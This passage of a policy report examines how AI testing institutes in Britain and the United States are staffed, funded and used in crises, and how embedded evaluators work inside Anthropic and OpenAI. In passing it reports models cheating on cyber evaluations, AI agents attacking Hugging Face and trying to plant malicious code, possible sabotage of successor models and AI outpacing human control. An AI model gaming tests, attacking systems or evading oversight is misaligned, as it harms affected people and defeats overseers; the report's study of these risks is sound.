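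Britain has traditionally relied on generalist civil servants, who move between departments and learn each subject on the job. They can negotiate access to models and draft advice, but they can't tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the skill or because somebody set up the tools badly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants technical knowledge even in its managers. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, is for someone who knows enough to challenge the researchers and recommend stopping a failing project, though it does not require experience as a machine learning researcher.

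### How to recruit on government pay

AISI pays most of its recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. It can do so because it hires outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff and adds a technical allowance to the normal salary. At the top level, the allowance almost doubles a recruit's pay, adding £70,395 to a salary of £74,605. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the basic salary to a pension.

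This is still far below what AI companies pay. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. Mahmood notes that even the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, while the main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025.

AISI's salary ceiling of £145,000 is about $195,000, almost the same as the American limit. AISI has therefore built a team of more than 100 specialists at pay that US agencies could already offer. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the American centre would find it harder to recruit at the same pay. But its budget would have kept it small even if recruiting had been easy.

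AISI offers its staff much that is hard to find elsewhere. They can test models before release, use large amounts of computing power, publish research and influence the government without having to help sell a product. Some described the job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", a limited period of public service before they return to better pay. AISI also borrows people from other employers on secondment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the American centre should recruit people for tours of duty too, and that this would take more money.

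Government work has drawbacks besides lower pay. The programme manager must pass a security check that normally requires five years' residence in the UK, which excludes many foreign specialists. Mint reports that staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. In the United States, recruits may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. An early employee of a successful AI company could lose more money from that sale than from several years of lower pay.

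There is little public evidence on vacancies and departures. The Associated Press reports that people have left CAISSI, but doesn't say how many. The centre lost two directors in 2026, and CNA relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In a body of 20 to 30 people, they would be at least a tenth of the staff. AISI was advertising jobs in August, but advertisements don't show how many jobs are vacant or how long they take to fill.

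### American proposals for hiring

The House bill that would put the American centre into law is also meant to make hiring easier. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the commerce secretary could appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay each of them up to the vice president's salary. The secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's staffing gaps, and the centre could exchange specialists with similar institutes in friendly countries.

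Fifteen well-paid experts would make a big difference to a centre with 25 employees, but much less of one to a centre the size of AISI. The bill also ends the centre's legal existence five years after it becomes law. That would not deter someone who wants to stay for two years, but a senior evaluator who might stay for a decade would have to rely on Congress to renew the centre.

The bill's $20 million a year may reflect House procedure more than anyone's estimate of need. Transformer reports that a rule bars such bills from authorising more than the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's author, said in September that the bill could join a larger package for a floor vote in December.

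Mahmood asks for $50–100 million a year and several changes to hiring. One would let each agency head hire up to 20 AI experts on special terms, as the Pentagon already can. Another would give the centre first choice of recruits from the US Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. In its first month, the Tech Force attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest for about 1,000 places. That suggests many people would accept a short government job, though probably few of them could test a frontier model.

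Mahmood also wants a Tech Force Reserve, starting at the Pentagon, whose members could keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. A reservist could spend 26 five-day weeks on evaluations, more than half a full-time post. This would suit academics and retired engineers, but it would work badly for testing if reservists came from AI companies, because an OpenAI employee, for example, would be examining a competitor's unreleased model.

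The government could also pay an outside body to hire the specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls on the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research centre. An outside organisation would run it, so it would not have to follow federal pay scales. But some of the experts would then work for a contractor, and the government would still need enough specialists of its own to judge the contractor's work.

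### An illustrative workload

How many evaluators an institute needs depends on how many models it tests and how thoroughly. Suppose developers release 20 important models a year, and the institute tests each one in four risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and safeguards. If six people work for four weeks on each area, the total is

20 releases × 4 areas × 6 people × 4 weeks = 1,920 person-weeks

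If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year, that takes about 44 full-time evaluators. All these inputs are assumptions, although 44 weeks is about what remains after AISI's advertised leave, public holidays, training and volunteering days.

| Change to the assumptions | Person-weeks of testing | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,920 | 44 |
| 15 releases a year | 1,440 | 33 |
| 40 releases a year | 3,840 | 87 |
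| Two risk areas | 960 | 22 |
| Eight weeks for each model | 3,840 | 87 |
| Evaluators spend half their time building new tests | 1,920 | 87 |

Fifteen releases a year is close to AISI's experience, since it studied a little over 30 systems in its first two years. Four weeks is also realistic. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days. A bill introduced in November would require a National Security Agency review within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

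The bottom row is probably the most realistic. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and an institute whose whole staff is always testing the latest release will have no good tests for the next one.

Annual averages also hide busy periods. Each model in the example occupies 24 people for four weeks, so 44 evaluators can't fully cover two at once. If releases came at random, an average of 1.5 models would be in testing, but about a fifth of the time there would be three or more, which would take at least 72 people. Actual releases may be more bunched, since AI companies watch one another closely. An institute can test some models less thoroughly, ask developers to wait, or employ spare evaluators who do research in quiet weeks.

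### What the money buys

If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including pay, benefits and office costs, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The 44 evaluators in the first example would cost about $13 million a year, and the 87 in the last about $26 million. CAISSI could therefore afford neither team. The $20 million in the House bill would pay for only the smaller one. AISI's budget is at least three times the cost of the larger team, so it can also cover research, computing and grants.

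Computing costs vary widely. A typical successful run of Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a dozen such runs would cost about $2,000. Searching for ways around a model's safeguards can cost far more. OpenAI used about 200,000 hours of chip time on one part of its search for ways around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000. Doing the same for 20 models would cost $8 million, most of CAISSI's annual budget.

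If computing and other costs took 40% of the $10 million, the rest would pay for 20 people, who could test about nine models a year to the standard in the example. But Mahmood lists 15 tasks that the White House's AI plan gave the centre, including helping to organise an AI hackathon and publishing research on bias in Chinese models. A government that wants more testing without more money could start by giving the centre fewer tasks.

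### How far automation could reduce the need for staff

Software already does much of the repetitive work. AISI's Inspect framework runs and scores its tests, which can include thousands of questions about anthrax, too many for a team to enter manually. AISI also wants its programme manager to be willing to use AI tools, including coding agents, in daily work. Such agents might reduce the time staff spend building cyber ranges, which now takes months.

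People still have to decide what to test, check that the tasks are fair, and investigate strange results. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a high automatic score may mean only that the model exploited a fault in the test. A second model can read the records and flag suspicious steps, but it may miss the same problems as the first, especially if the same company built both. Automated tests also need supervision, since AISI's staff took three days to notice the July 2026 accident.

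Suppose running and scoring tests takes half of the evaluators' time, and automation removes 60% of that work. The total workload then falls by 30%, and the institute in the first example needs 31 evaluators instead of 44. But AISI has found that a model's abilities can jump between releases. If the institute also tested ten updated models a year, it would need 46 evaluators even with automation. Automation is therefore more likely to increase the amount of testing than to reduce the number of staff.

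### Moving between companies and institutes

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety as of July, led OpenAI's work on alignment, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Critics worry that such staff will favour former colleagues or a company they hope to join.

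Tours of duty make the second worry more serious, because the institute expects its evaluators to leave and AI companies are the obvious next employers. AISI has reported serious flaws in every leading model it tested, which makes crude favouritism unlikely. But evaluators who trained at AI companies may share those companies' ideas about which risks matter and how much testing is enough. That subtler bias would be harder to detect, and AISI's confidentiality rules make it difficult for outsiders to check for it.

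Staff may be biased in the other direction too. People who give up a large salary to work on AI risks probably think the risks are grave, and may read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger. According to Mint, many AISI staff privately want more government intervention. An institute can reduce both biases by hiring a mix of people from companies, universities and the intelligence services, and by asking outsiders to review its methods. It could also publish how many of its evaluators join a developer within two years of leaving.

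Financial conflicts are easier to remove. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 its value could soon reach $900 billion. Few institutes can expect every recruit to make that kind of sacrifice, so those with a strict rule on shares will lose some good candidates.

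### Taking scarce people from other work

An engineer who joins an institute might otherwise have protected a hospital's computers or taught at a university. The public gains less in that case than if the engineer would otherwise have improved a commercial chatbot. AISI's hundred or so specialists are few compared with the staff of the AI companies, but they may be a large share of the people in Britain who can test a frontier model.

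Bodies within the same government are also starting to compete for staff. The October package that gave AISI £120 million included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's computers and £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue agents. All of these will want people with skills like those of AISI's staff. In Washington, a bill would bring AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies into the main civilian cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. If these bodies recruit separately, they may outbid one another. They could instead hire jointly and lend staff to whichever body is busiest.

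Grants let an institute use specialists without hiring them. By February 2026, AISI's Alignment Project had £27 million from the institute and its partners and was supporting 60 research projects, an average of up to £450,000 each. University researchers can do this work while still teaching. They are less useful for secret or urgent tests, because they may lack security clearance and can't always stop other work for four weeks when a new model arrives.

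## Who acts when an institute gives a warning?

Even a well-staffed institute can warn a government that is not ready to act. Someone must receive the warning, have the authority to respond, and have practised what to do. Britain had to meet all three requirements in the autumn of 2026. In October the government announced new security measures, and in late November attackers forced a large ministry offline. Three days later AISI warned the prime minister that AI might outrun human control.

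### The measures of 12 October

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists the October measures. Officials would use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government computers, extending two pilots that had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office thought such incidents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers would also consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, should cover AI systems that evade human oversight.

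Only the first of these measures was already in operation. The others were promises to study a problem, and the government gave no date for finishing the studies. But they show that the government had noticed several gaps more than six weeks before the attack on the ministry.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), explained the measures in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by recalling that early laws protecting children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred experts but no law to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2026) had told the chair of the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

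### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays British pensions and benefits. On the evening of Thursday 26 November, it took down several online services because of a cyberattack, including those for the state pension and Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the government had prepared for this and followed a "well-rehearsed plan", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Payments continued, and the department put 600 extra staff on its helplines. It also promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, but pension and disability benefit services were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

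Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled" because of its speed and nature. According to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Record, it was still unknown at the start of December how the attackers got in, whether AI only helped them or ran the intrusion itself, which agency had made the assessment, and who was responsible. The DWP said it had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost.

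IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the prime minister's statement as a completed forensic finding. It also reports the NCSC's view that, in the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks, attackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools so that the models could plan steps, examine the results and try again, and that they exploited old weaknesses, with AI mainly making the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If that was also true of the attack on the DWP, the ministry would have gained more from repairing known flaws than from another AISI evaluation. The government has not named the AI tools involved, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether testing them before release could have helped.

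The first response seems to have been good, because somebody had the authority to switch off services that millions of people use and did so without waiting for proof of who or what was attacking. Legal preparation was weaker. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require hospitals, energy and water companies, data centres and others to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it appears to leave out government services. After the attack, 10 Downing Street promised only an amendment requiring the government to review whether the bill should cover government services. Burnham also ordered an investigation into the cause, a review of lessons from the DWP, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

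### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent their warning on Sunday 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They thought the prospect of recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on Monday and had it published that afternoon.

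The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their main conclusion. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

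ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the prime minister's warning to AISI's estimates of how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks. AISI previously estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every eight months, which means nearly threefold growth in a year. Its February estimate was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth.

This is good evidence that models are getting better at hacking. It is weaker evidence that they will soon improve themselves without people, because AI research also involves choosing which experiments to run and getting enough computing power to run them. The lack of evidence that today's safety techniques work doesn't mean that they will fail. But the directors were open about their uncertainty, and a government can start planning on much weaker evidence than it would need to ban a model.

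Burnham also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to ITPro, these were attacks reported to the NCSC. Without the totals, it is hard to know how alarming the increase is. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, and more may have looked for signs of it after the NCSC published guidance on such attacks in November.

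The prime minister responded with his new AI Cabinet Committee and four "guardrails" that he wants the G20, the group of major economies, to agree in 2027:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

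AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and to offer its expertise to other countries. The guardrails are still aims, and they do not specify who would intervene or how much danger would justify it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists as the first gap Britain's failure to define which harms and risks are acceptable. An agreement that binds American developers looks unlikely while President Trump insists that a "strong and smart" president is the only guardrail AI needs (quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

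### Early warning or late reaction?

The government reacted late to the danger of cyberattacks, which it had already described. In April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers, told business leaders that new AI models were learning to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. On 3 November, the NCSC forecast that AI-powered malware would very probably feature in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. The government did try to act on this danger with the October pilots, but Burnham ordered the check of every department's defences only after attackers had reached the DWP, more than seven months after his predecessors' ministers wrote to businesses.

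The warning about self-improvement came at an earlier stage, because no AI system is known to have escaped human control permanently. Burnham announced his cabinet committee the day after AISI wrote to him, which is quick for any government. But he already knew of the danger. In September, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI, and the former minister Darren Jones had called for an international treaty. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that when the Liberal Democrat leader asked him that day about Anthropic withholding a model from AISI, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe.

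The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought Burnham had needed both the attack and the letter to become "truly exercised" about AI, and that this reflected poorly on him. The attack and the letter arrived within three days of each other, so no one can say which mattered more. Burnham might have done much less if AISI had written the same letter in a quiet week. An institute cannot count on a cyberattack to get a minister's attention, which is one reason to agree beforehand what a minister must do when it gives a warning.

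### Planning for a crisis that nobody can predict

A government cannot write a separate plan for every possible AI crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) applies a method that defence ministries use when they do not know which enemy they will face.

Planners begin with a few different scenarios and list the tasks the government would have to do in each, such as confirming what has happened or warning hospitals. They set a standard for each task, for example reaching the developer's security team within an hour at any time of day, and work out what people, equipment, information and legal powers meeting it would take. They then compare this list with what the country has. Gaps that appear in several scenarios usually come first, because filling them helps whichever crisis occurs. Finally, planners rehearse the scenarios and correct the list.

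The table below applies the method to Britain in a simplified form.

| Capability | Agents attack a ministry | Developer is about to release a dangerous model | Dangerous model is free to download | Britain in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who can judge the danger | Needed | Needed | Needed | AISI and the NCSC |
| Contact with the developer at any hour | Needed if a developer runs the agents | Needed | Useful | Depends on working relationships |
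| Fast warnings to hospitals and companies | Needed | Needed | Needed | NCSC, but organisations may ignore its advice |
| Authority to switch off public services | Needed | Not needed | Needed if attacks follow | The DWP used it in November |
| Power to delay a release | No help | Needed | Too late | None |
| Rehearsed plan for incidents with AI agents | Needed | Not needed | Needed if attacks follow | Work began by October |

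Much of the political argument in Britain is about the power to delay a release, which helps in only one of these three scenarios. Better warnings help in all three and do not need an act of Parliament. The power to delay may still deserve priority if releasing a dangerous model would do far more harm than the other two crises. So planners also have to estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is, and for advanced AI those estimates are mostly guesses.

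A completed table can also create false confidence, because a country may have a specialist team and a warning system and still fail if the team does not know whom to call.

### Why roles and triggers need fixing in advance

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (March 2026) argues that roles and triggers must be fixed in advance. A trigger is a result that obliges a named person to take a particular step. Agreeing on triggers beforehand saves time in an emergency. It is also fairer, because a developer and a government can negotiate more calmly before either knows which company's launch is at stake. Once they know, the developer has a release date to protect and the minister may be afraid of offending a company the country relies on.

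Triggers based on AI tests need care because the results depend partly on chance. Suppose a minister must act if a model completes a simulated attack in at least six of ten runs. A model that succeeds in 60% of runs in the long run would still fall short of six in about 37% of such tests, while a model that succeeds in only 40% would reach six in about 17% of them. The minister would therefore miss many dangerous models and sometimes act against a less capable one.

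One solution is to have several triggers. A single success in ten runs could require AISI to tell the NCSC within a day and repeat the test. A model with a 30% success rate would set off that trigger 97% of the time, and a false alarm would take only some staff time. A request to delay the release could require more runs and a check of whether attackers can get past the safeguards. The government would also have to revise its triggers regularly. Models released in 2026 have already beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, so a trigger might become useless within a year.

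### A dangerous model one week before release

Suppose an institute finds that a new model can break into a simulated hospital network in most test runs, and that the institute's testers can get past the model's safeguards within hours. The developer, an American company, plans to release the model in a week.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The developer and the NCSC, then the AI minister and the prime minister | The developer and the Commerce Department, then defence, energy and intelligence agencies and the White House |
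| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer |
| What law applies | None that covers a test result directly | No federal law that covers a test result directly; export controls apply only to foreign users |
| Time limit for a decision | None, apart from the developer's launch date | None, apart from the developer's launch date |
| Where the chain is weakest | Between the government and the developer | Inside the government, and then between it and the developer |

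In Britain, a warning should get through quickly because the AI Security Institute (AISI) already reports to both developers and the NCSC. The government's page on AISI now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, where Narayan, who attends cabinet, also works. Burnham could convene his new committee on Tuesday and phone the company's chief executive, as he did with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November.

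Burnham could then ask the company for a delay, and it might agree. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. If the company refused, Burnham could not overrule it. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations, but they would have to argue that a test result meant an emergency was about to happen. Britain also could not enforce the regulations on servers in California.

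The NCSC would spend the rest of the week warning hospitals. It might have to be vague about the reason, because AISI tests unreleased products in confidence. It could still tell hospitals to fix known weaknesses, since recent attackers have exploited those. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT team might not be able to fix them in six days.

In the United States, the difficulty would start earlier. The Commerce Department, the White House office that CAISSI's staff reportedly answer to informally, and Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force might each try to take charge, or each assume that another had. CAISSI also had no permanent head in November to insist on a decision.

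Once someone in Washington took charge, they would have more influence than anyone in London. In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, and Anthropic apparently did. A request to postpone a launch might work just as well. The Commerce Department could also restrict exports, as it did with two Anthropic models in June, but the developer could still release the model to Americans. State laws would add little, because California and New York require urgent reports of incidents, and a worrying test result is unlikely to count as one.

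The two countries therefore need different changes. Britain needs leverage over foreign developers, and its new committee still has to decide in advance when it would ask for a delay and what it would do if refused. The United States could improve its position within a day if the president named one official to receive CAISSI's warnings and a deputy to cover that official's absences.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

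The scenario assumes that an institute finds the danger in a test. Many warnings will instead come from accidents, which governments will hear about only if somebody reports them. On 4 September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. The business committee's list of gaps, published in November, includes Britain's lack of mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

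The 24-hour rule in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill only part of that gap. It would require victims to report an attack, so a British hospital would have to tell the authorities about a break-in, but it might not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The developer running the agent might know, but the rule would not require it to say so. Australia learned of the agent in its Medicare website only because OpenAI sent an email. A useful system needs reports from both victims and developers, and somebody to compare them.

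Near misses are harder to define. In AISI's July accident, only a volunteer's refusal kept an agent's malicious code out of a public software project. An attack that failed this narrowly is worth reporting, since the next volunteer may be less careful. But agents very often try forbidden things in tests designed to tempt them, and a rule that covered every attempt would overwhelm officials with reports. The duty to report could be limited to cases where an agent reaches a real system or person outside the test.

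Companies may also hide near misses if reporting them leads to a fine. American pilots can report theirs in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. AISI could receive British reports on the same terms, but it would have to report its own accidents to somebody else.

### Rehearsing the response

Exercises are an easy way to find out whether a plan works. In a tabletop exercise, officials and company representatives receive news of an invented crisis in stages and explain what they would do at each point. An exercise based on the scenario above could start with an email from AISI on a Friday evening. Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's message in a public inbox, a problem that a rehearsal could have revealed beforehand.

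The DWP's plan suggests that rehearsal helps, at least when officials have to switch something off. Restoring the services took much longer, and some were still down almost a week later. The department had to make sure the attackers were gone, so the delay does not mean the plan failed. But an exercise that ends when the services go offline omits most of what the public experiences. The World Internet Conference's assessment found that few countries rehearse with others.

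Speed is a particular problem with AI agents. Jade Leung of AISI told The Star that she loses sleep over "the relative speed of the technology" compared with the governments that have to respond. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and a ministry might need that long just to arrange its first meeting. Technical staff should therefore have the authority to make some decisions, such as disconnecting an infected system, at night without asking a minister.

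### Should the testers run the emergency?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged American centre, CAISI+, which would also coordinate the response to an AI crisis. This would solve the problem of unanswered warnings, because the people who understood the danger could start the response themselves. They would know which model was involved, how it behaved in tests and whom to call at the company. Agencies would also have a single place to ask for help.

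The objection is that testing and emergency management are different jobs. Evaluators spend months designing experiments and explaining how uncertain the results are. Emergency managers have to make decisions at short notice with poor information, and they need working relationships with police forces, hospitals and power companies. AISI is careful never to declare a system safe, which is right for a scientific body, but someone running an emergency eventually has to tell a hospital that it can reconnect its computers.

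An institute that managed emergencies would also have conflicts of interest. If it had tested a model and missed the danger, it would be managing the consequences of its own mistake, and in July AISI itself caused an incident. If declaring a crisis brought the institute more power and money, ministers might suspect its warnings. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Developers might also share less with an institute that manages emergencies, for the same reasons they might share less with a regulator.

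It would probably be better for an existing emergency body to lead and for the institute to send it a small team. Britain already does something similar with science. In a national emergency, an expert group called SAGE advises ministers, who make the decisions. Before a crisis, the government would have to name the institute's team, obtain its security clearances and include it in exercises. It would also have to pay for spare staff, because if half of CAISSI's small staff joined a crisis team for a month, very few people would be left to test models released in the meantime.

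## Could private auditors or an international network do the work instead?

A government could leave most of the testing to private evaluators or share it with other countries. Either option would cost less than a full national institute. Private evaluation expanded quickly in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. How much the public can rely on such an evaluator depends on who pays it, who chooses it, who sees its results and who can act on them.

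### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months and use some of the same systems as its staff. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them about the same access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

The best argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that some dangers arise before a model is finished, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model still in development might also try to sabotage its successor. Apollo, a London company that tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that other risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use the model. An institute that receives a model a few weeks before launch will miss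 most of these risks.

Anthropic has given one evaluator, the non-profit METR, unusually broad access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

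Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

METR had already shown that it would disagree with Anthropic in public. On 5 November, it published the results of an investigation that began before Amodei's pledge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These findings were awkward for Anthropic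 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Outsiders can check very little of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the conclusions harder to verify, but argued that the details would help other developers speed up and so increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for not publishing the evidence, but it gives Anthropic little reason to withhold it from a government institute that can keep secrets.

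### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and correct training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

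| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can challenge |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited, at an early stage | Less than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | – | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
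| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing | A handful of models for six weeks | Results on released models only, with redactions |

The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. More seriously, Transluce may not publish results about internal models. One of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so Transluce could not have published any findings about it.

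Contact with employees is another weak point. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries an NPR report, says OpenAI has a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

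Employees may in any case be cautious. OpenAI fired three people in October and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Either way, employees with concerns have a reason to wait for permission before talking to evaluators.

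In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The pilots had barely begun by early December, so it is too soon to say whether they will produce important findings.

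Even generous access doesn't help much if an evaluator has too little time. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident.

No evaluator at either company can stop a training run or a launch, but Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can overrule the managers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

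### What the White House accord added

The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September extended the idea beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dismisses its auditor breaks no law. According to the AP, the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

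OpenAI counts its four evaluators towards its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz thought plausible. This suggests that the accord requires less than Altman had promised 17 days earlier. A developer can apparently satisfy the White House with a six-week pilot on terms it largely set itself.

The accord may still have done some good. Before September, a company that refused outside auditors could say that nobody expected it to have them. Now journalists and investors can ask each signatory who its auditor is and what the auditor may see. But they cannot compel an answer, and the promise is so general that they would have little to judge an answer against.

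### When the developer chooses its own auditor

A developer that selects and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. Suppose an audit brings in $2 million a year, and a harsh report cuts the chance that the developer will hire the same firm again from 90% to 50%. The report then costs the auditor $800,000 in expected income the following year. Even honest staff might respond to this pressure by deciding a close question in the company's favor, or by concluding that a worrying result needs another month of checking.

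The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, gave a similar warning to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reported it in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*. The group said that companies might be reluctant to keep auditors who did truly independent and rigorous work.

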